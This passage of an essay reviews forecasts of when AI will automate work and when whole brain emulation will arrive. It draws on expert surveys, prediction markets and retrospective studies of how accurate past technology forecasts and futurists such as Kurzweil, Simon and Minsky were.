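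The questions about particular jobs look like a better explanation. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents consider examples such as truck drivers and surgeons, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. This reminds them that the date for "all" depends on the slowest case. The same is true of the date for every task, but respondents who haven't just been thinking about hard cases may picture a generally clever machine instead. If so, 2098 is the more considered answer. It could also be too late. The definition requires only that machines could do the job, but respondents may have overlooked this and imagined jobs such as priest or athlete, where customers may want a human anyway.

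Nobody has run an experiment that would separate these explanations, for instance by asking about all tasks after the same questions about truck drivers and surgeons. Until someone does, a reader has no good reason to quote 2042 without 2098. AI Impacts usually puts the earlier date first, though it admitted in 2022 that leaving the other answers out of its headline forecast was biased.

Wording also has a smaller effect within the question about tasks. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes asking some respondents how many years it will take to reach a given probability, and others what the probability is for a given number of years. Respondents given fixed years tend to predict later dates, although someone with a settled view would give matching answers to both versions.

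The surveys are more reliable about the direction of change than about specific dates. Researchers expect automation considerably sooner than they used to. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted date for automating all tasks moved about 12 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. By the end of 2024, the two dates had moved another 5 and 18 years earlier, respectively.

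### A panel and a prediction site

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions) about AGI. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

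Leaving out the condition makes the forecast sound more confident than it was. A 50% chance by 2050, given an 80% chance that it happens this century at all, is a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which must be some years later. (This treats the two medians as if they came from one person, so it is only approximate.)

Asking what a panel will agree on also makes results easy to misreport. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to describe AI progress by 2030 as rapid, but the institute presented this in an earlier report as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a critic noticed.

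A looser definition produces very different answers. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining "AGI" as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said it already exists, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. This was a small online poll by a trade publication, so the percentages don't deserve much weight. A researcher could also believe that AGI in this sense already exists and still not expect the institute's version until 2050.

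Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts, has two well-known questions about general AI. In late July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second system has to pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car, which takes some physical skill, among other things. About 1,900 people had made forecasts on the second question.

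According to a 2025 review by the writer Benjamin Todd, the median forecast for that stronger question was about 50 years away in 2020 but had fallen to 2031 by December 2024. It has since moved slightly later, while most other forecasts were getting earlier. A forecast that people can revise every day should reflect new evidence faster than a survey published 21 months after it was conducted. But the forecast also changes when different people take part, and Metaculus doesn't choose its forecasters for their expertise.

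The main results span more than sixty years, from 2032 on Metaculus to 2098 for all occupations. Differing definitions explain much of that spread, but not all of it. The institute's AGI needs no physical skills, so it should be easier to build than a machine that can do every task, yet the institute's experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents did. It is too early to tell which date is closest, though Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most groups underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months.

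### What neuroscientists expect of emulation

Surveys about whole brain emulation are much rarer. The most useful is *What Are Memories Made Of?* by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie, published in *PLOS One* in 2025. They questioned 312 neuroscientists, some of them specialists in how brains store memories. The survey was mostly about memory, but it also covered when people would achieve whole brain emulation for three species.

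| Species | Approximate neurons | Median date for emulation |
|---|---|---|
| The roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | 2045 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2065 |
| Human | 86 billion | 2125 |

Schons's optimistic date for a human brain emulation is the late 2040s, but the median neuroscientist surveyed doesn't expect even a mouse emulation by then. Rahnev would be shocked to see mind uploading by 2125, which makes him more pessimistic than the median neuroscientist, at least if respondents understood emulation as he understands uploading.

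About 70% of the neuroscientists thought that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but they didn't agree on which physical details an emulation would need to copy or how fine a scan would have to be. They gave a median probability of about 40% that anyone could, even in theory, build a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. That seems inconsistent with a 50% chance of human emulation by 2125, but respondents may have expected emulations to use recordings from living brains as well, or may have given the date assuming that emulation is possible.

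The sample may also be biased. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of preserving people's brains after death, and neuroscientists who find that idea absurd may have been less inclined to answer his questions. If so, a representative group might have given even later dates. On the other hand, few neuroscientists work on emulation, and many may not have followed how quickly the cost of mapping neurons has fallen.

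The neuroscientists probably thought of a round number of years, as most of Ford's AI researchers seem to have done. Counted from 2025, their dates for the worm, mouse and human are 20, 40 and 100 years away. The spacing of the dates also suggests that they weren't calculating. A mouse has over 200,000 times as many neurons as the worm, but its date is only 20 years later. A human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse, and the human date is 60 years after that. There could be good reasons for this spacing, since the worm is unusually awkward to measure and researchers can't experiment on people as they do on mice.

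## Forecasts that have come due

The neuroscientists' earliest median date is 2045, for the worm, so nobody will know for years how good their judgement was. Several researchers have checked collections of older forecasts, most about technology in general and a few about thinking machines.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific careers in industry and universities grade each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as a hit if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% were hits.

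The hit rate was about 80% for computing and communication and below 50% for every other field. The graders gave some of their best marks to the business use of computers and satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, had already noticed this pattern in the Hudson Institute's forecasts. He thought that someone extrapolating from past progress in 1966 would have expected far more change in materials, transport and medicines than occurred, and would have underestimated only electronics.

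Brain emulation needs progress in both areas. Predicting when computers will be fast enough is a question about computing, where Kahn and Wiener did well. Recording from living tissue and interpreting a scan are closer to biology and medicine, where their forecasts did not do well.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, which is ambiguous. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) inferred their meaning from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds between five to one against and five to one in favor, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. Each item on the main list should therefore have had a chance above 83%, and at least 83 of the 100 should have come true.

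It is harder to say whether 45 hits is a good result, because nobody in 1967 asked other informed people to guess about the same list. Some items, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were also so vague that the graders disagreed about them.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found a similar rate among older American predictions, fewer than half of which had come true or were coming true. Specialists predicted the future of their own field no better than other people did, and predictions about a technology's social effects were less accurate than those about the technology itself.

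### Accuracy at longer distances

A forecast that something will exist "by 2000" counts as a hit whether it arrives in 1970 or 1999, so these results are weak evidence about timing. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared the predicted and actual dates of about 300 forecasts. Of the nine forecast features they tested, only the method and the distance into the future made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

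They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This is a problem for dating brain emulation, because most of the available dates come from expert judgement. Long data series exist for computing power and the cost of mapping neurons, but not for progress in learning to turn a scan into a working model.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, extended the work for the US defence department in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes her warning against forecasts that lack dates, measures and testable events. A third study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), used only forecasts for at least ten years ahead, and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology.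 The forecasts came from 16 documents, mostly reports by governments and international bodies, which the funder had chosen partly for their rigour. Her team could verify 435 of the 761 usable forecasts.

She counted a forecast as a hit if the event came within 30% of the predicted wait. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 35% of the forecasts were hits, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses.

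| Group | Forecasts | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend in numbers | 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend in words | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or economic models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgement | 61 | 16% |
| 10 years ahead | 47 | 34% |
| 11 to 20 years ahead | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years ahead | 260 | 36% |

(The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.)

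Forecasts of more than 20 years did as well as 10-year forecasts, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Fye and colleagues, because the allowed error grows with forecast length. A 30-year forecast that is off by eight years counts as a hit, while a 10-year forecast that is off by four doesn't. If errors grew in proportion to forecast length, the hit rate would stay flat, as it did here. Mullins also plotted the errors in years against forecast length and saw no trend beyond a slight slope, which she attributed to twelve outliers. But the plot can't include forecasts of events that never happened.

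The same gap weakens her finding that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. She could calculate a timing error only when the predicted event had occurred, as it had for 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. The other 187 hadn't come true. Some of these predicted a value that a quantity never reached, but any that predicted a new invention gave a date that was too early.

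Expert judgement may not deserve its place at the bottom of the table. Nearly all of those forecasts came from a single study, published by the RAND Corporation in 1964, and several were so badly worded that they seemed to predict things that already existed, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Similarly, half of the hits from numerical trends, at the top of the table, came from one NASA report. Without that report, their hit rate falls to about 37%, no better than that of models.

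Mullins concluded that every method beat random guessing, but her test could only show whether a method was clearly worse than guessing. The experts passed even though their rate was slightly below the 21% for guessing, because there were too few forecasts to show that they were clearly worse. The four other methods in the table do beat 21% by more than luck would explain.

Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, was not satisfied with it either. Its *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, partly because Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that NASA's ground stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so she marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. Open Philanthropy also complains that old forecasts rarely include probabilities,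 so nobody can test their calibration. It looked for a study of varied long-range forecasts without these faults and didn't find one.

### Are futurists any good?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted a simpler test. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he asked a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these three because they had become famous for their stories rather than for predicting well. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, and Karnofsky used the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

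| Writer | All predictions | About what technology could do | Hardest to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation, but he wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's bad, and called the combined record of Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke "mediocre" but not "hopeless".

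Most of these predictions had no clear date. Arb usually estimated one from how far ahead the same writer's dated predictions were on average, so the percentages are better evidence about what would happen than about when. Only 18 predictions were about technology, hard to foresee and definitely dated, and 11 of those were correct.

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that many of their predictions were too vague or too far in the future to score. Among the futurists he could score, Patrick Dixon had the highest accuracy, at 10%. Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

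Part of the difference comes from how Karnofsky and Luu treat predictions that are roughly right. Karnofsky's percentages leave out 69 predictions that Arb called ambiguous or near misses. If those counted as misses, the combined rate for his three writers would fall from 44% to 37%. Luu prefers to score predictions as written. His example is nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Yegge got 4.5 out of 9 as written, and 7 or 8 with credit for being right about the general direction.

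The gap between 7% and 44% is probably due to the choice of people as well as strict grading. Luu's futurists made their names with bold visions of the future, and a cautious person would be less likely to get onto Wikipedia's list. Karnofsky's writers made some safe predictions, such as Heinlein's that nobody would travel in time.

Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a 50% hit rate on surprising predictions is enough for him to take that possibility seriously. He deliberately ignores how confident the forecasters were. Luu asks whether anyone should rely on a futurist's picture of the world, and the futurist's confidence matters a great deal to that question. A futurist who is right 45% of the time is useful if she gives her predictions a 45% chance, but misleading if she calls them very likely.

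Luu thinks the people who predicted well, including Yegge and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, did so because they knew their subjects in depth. That conflicts with what Wise found for 1890 to 1940. Luu admits that he chose these people from memory, which makes it easy to pick experts who were right and forget those who were wrong. He mentions one who was wrong, Steve Ballmer, who said when he was Microsoft's chief executive that the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share.

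### Four grades for Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019 in a 1999 book, and several people have since graded them. Stuart Armstrong organised volunteers to grade both lists. Luu graded a list on Wikipedia that an admirer of Kurzweil's had cited as evidence of his accuracy.

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, mostly for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
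| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | Those for 2009 | About as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | Those for 2019 | 52% false, and almost three times as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true |
| Luu | The list on Wikipedia | 7% correct |

The graders used different lists, so the four results aren't strictly comparable. But Kurzweil and the 2013 volunteers judged many of the same predictions, and he graded himself far more generously. The volunteers could also choose "weakly true", which Karnofsky counts as a success and Luu counts as a failure. In 2013, 27% of their verdicts were "true" and another 15% were "weakly true", so the share counted as right is either 27% or 42%, depending on how "weakly true" is treated.

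Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate over 20 years than over ten, which fits Fye and colleagues' finding that forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look. Luu blames Kurzweil's habit of assuming that exponential growth would continue, and even speed up, in almost every field. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this around 2029, so over those 15 years his predicted date had moved about 18 years later.

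Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, hasn't changed since 1999. Other forecasters once thought that date absurdly early, but it is now close to many median forecasts. His poor average record doesn't make the date wrong, but it is a good reason not to believe it merely because he said it.

### Simon and Minsky

The founders of AI research gave even earlier dates. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem by then.

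By 1967, when Simon's ten years were up, the best chess program could beat ordinary amateurs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, 40 years after Simon's forecast. The theorem he predicted took almost as long. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 60 years, though people can disagree about how important it was.

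In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his forecast came due between 1992 and 1997. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, but he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

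Like the failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, these failures can't show that experts generally predict human-level machine intelligence too early, because nobody can check the longer-range predictions yet. Simon's chess prediction is better evidence, because computers have since done what he predicted, so we can measure how far off he was.

### Benchmarks that fell early

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which people score AI systems, so people can see within a few years whether a forecast about one was too early or too late. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included many such questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast and argued in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that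 improved other people's forecasts.

The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that by 2025 an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. The participants also underestimated AI scores on other tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

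By the rule used earlier for Ann and Bob, the olympiad result multiplies the odds favouring the experts' view over the superforecasters' by almost four. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025, whose subjects also included renewable energy and weapons. Another 134 questions were still open.

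The misses on AI are also related, so it would be safer to treat them as one large surprise than as several. Participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and the same rapid improvement in language models then raised the scores on every test. Someone who failed to foresee that improvement would get all of the questions wrong.

Yet forecasters who had seen ChatGPT and its successors made a similar mistake. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress.

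### Marking AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might surpass people at AI research during 2027. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its predictions for 2025 and judged that progress had been slower than predicted, at about 65% of the forecast pace. In a July update they raised this to "more like 75%".

In the story, a company has AI programmers better than its best human ones by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 75% of that pace it would take about 31 months, until November 2027, and at 65% about 35 months, until March 2028. These estimates assume that the shortfall stays the same, but in the later chapters AI speeds up its own development, so a slow start could delay the end of the story by more.

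Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but they concluded that they had predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. They also estimated the size of the error, and readers can apply that figure to the rest of the story. Their predictions were still much closer to the actual pace of progress than the tournament's median forecasts. They presented the story as one plausible course of events, and their own medians were somewhat later than 2027, so the grade doesn't measure those medians directly.

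### Too late for the test, too early for the goal

Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, whereas Simon and Minsky badly overestimated its progress towards human-level intelligence. One explanation is that a benchmark is much smaller and better defined. Everyone knows what counts as success at the mathematical olympiad, and a company can collect similar problems, train a system on them and measure the improvement every week. Nobody has a list of everything a machine must do to match people at all intellectual work, so nobody can train for all of it or count how much is left. A forecaster who overlooks some of these tasks will give too early a date, however well she judges the others.

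Researchers also prefer to build benchmarks from problems that look difficult but solvable, because a test on which every system scores zero for decades is useless for comparing systems. This makes early success more likely on a benchmark than on a goal chosen for its importance.

Simon's chess prediction doesn't fit this explanation very well. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, yet his date was still 30 years too early. A well-defined goal makes a forecast checkable and helps people work towards the goal, but it doesn't guarantee that they will reach it sooner than expected. Computers in 1957 were also far too slow for the method that eventually worked, searching about 200 million positions a second.

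Chess also shows that someone can correctly predict when a machine will pass a test but be wrong about how soon general intelligence will follow. Many early researchers thought that a machine would have to be generally intelligent to play chess like a champion, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Even if Simon had correctly predicted 1997 for chess, he might still have expected human-level intelligence soon afterwards.

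The same applies to brain emulation. If someone maps a mouse's connectome five years earlier than Schons expects, a forecaster should bring forward her date for mapping a human brain, but move her date for a working human emulation by less.

### From two years to twenty-five

Forecasters in Koene's field could practise on short-range questions about mapping and recording. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has some of the best evidence on whether skill at those questions would carry over to dates decades away. From the 1980s he collected forecasts about matters such as elections, growth and defence spending, both from political and economic experts and from informed people forecasting outside their own subjects. He offered fixed sets of answers, so he could compare each forecast with a random choice.

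Most of the long-term forecasts he could score by the time of his 2005 book looked only three to five years ahead. The figures below are calculated from his accuracy scores, as reported by Open Philanthropy.

| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probability and how often events happened | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1 to 2 years ahead | 15 points | 16% |
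| Experts, mostly 3 to 5 years ahead | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1 to 2 years ahead | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3 to 5 years ahead | 14 points | 13% |

Tetlock later wrote that his experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and that there was no evidence anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. The decline in the table is small, and the non-experts' probabilities were slightly better calibrated at the longer range, although people often cite his remarks as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless. More strikingly, neither experts nor non-experts predicted much even one or two years ahead.

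His next project found "superforecasters" who did much better, but most of its questions closed within six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were on the right side of 50% no more often than chance, while superforecasters still did substantially better. Superforecasters were also roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. That is encouraging, but a year is very short compared with the wait for a human emulation.

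In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues reported on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as the forecasts looked further ahead, and there the specialists had no advantage even at short range. So short-range skill can carry over to longer forecasts, at least in some subjects, and a lack of it is a reason to doubt them.

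Tetlock's team had deliberately chosen things that rarely change. A forecaster could do well on most of the countries by predicting no change, and could look up how often countries had built bombs or lost territory before. Neither method helps much in predicting the date of the first human emulation. Predicting that it won't happen is a good forecast for most years, but doesn't help a planner estimate when it will.

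The 2022 tournament was meant partly to test whether people who forecast well over a few years hold different views about the rest of the century. Even if they do, that wouldn't show that their views are right, and some of the questions don't come due until 2100.
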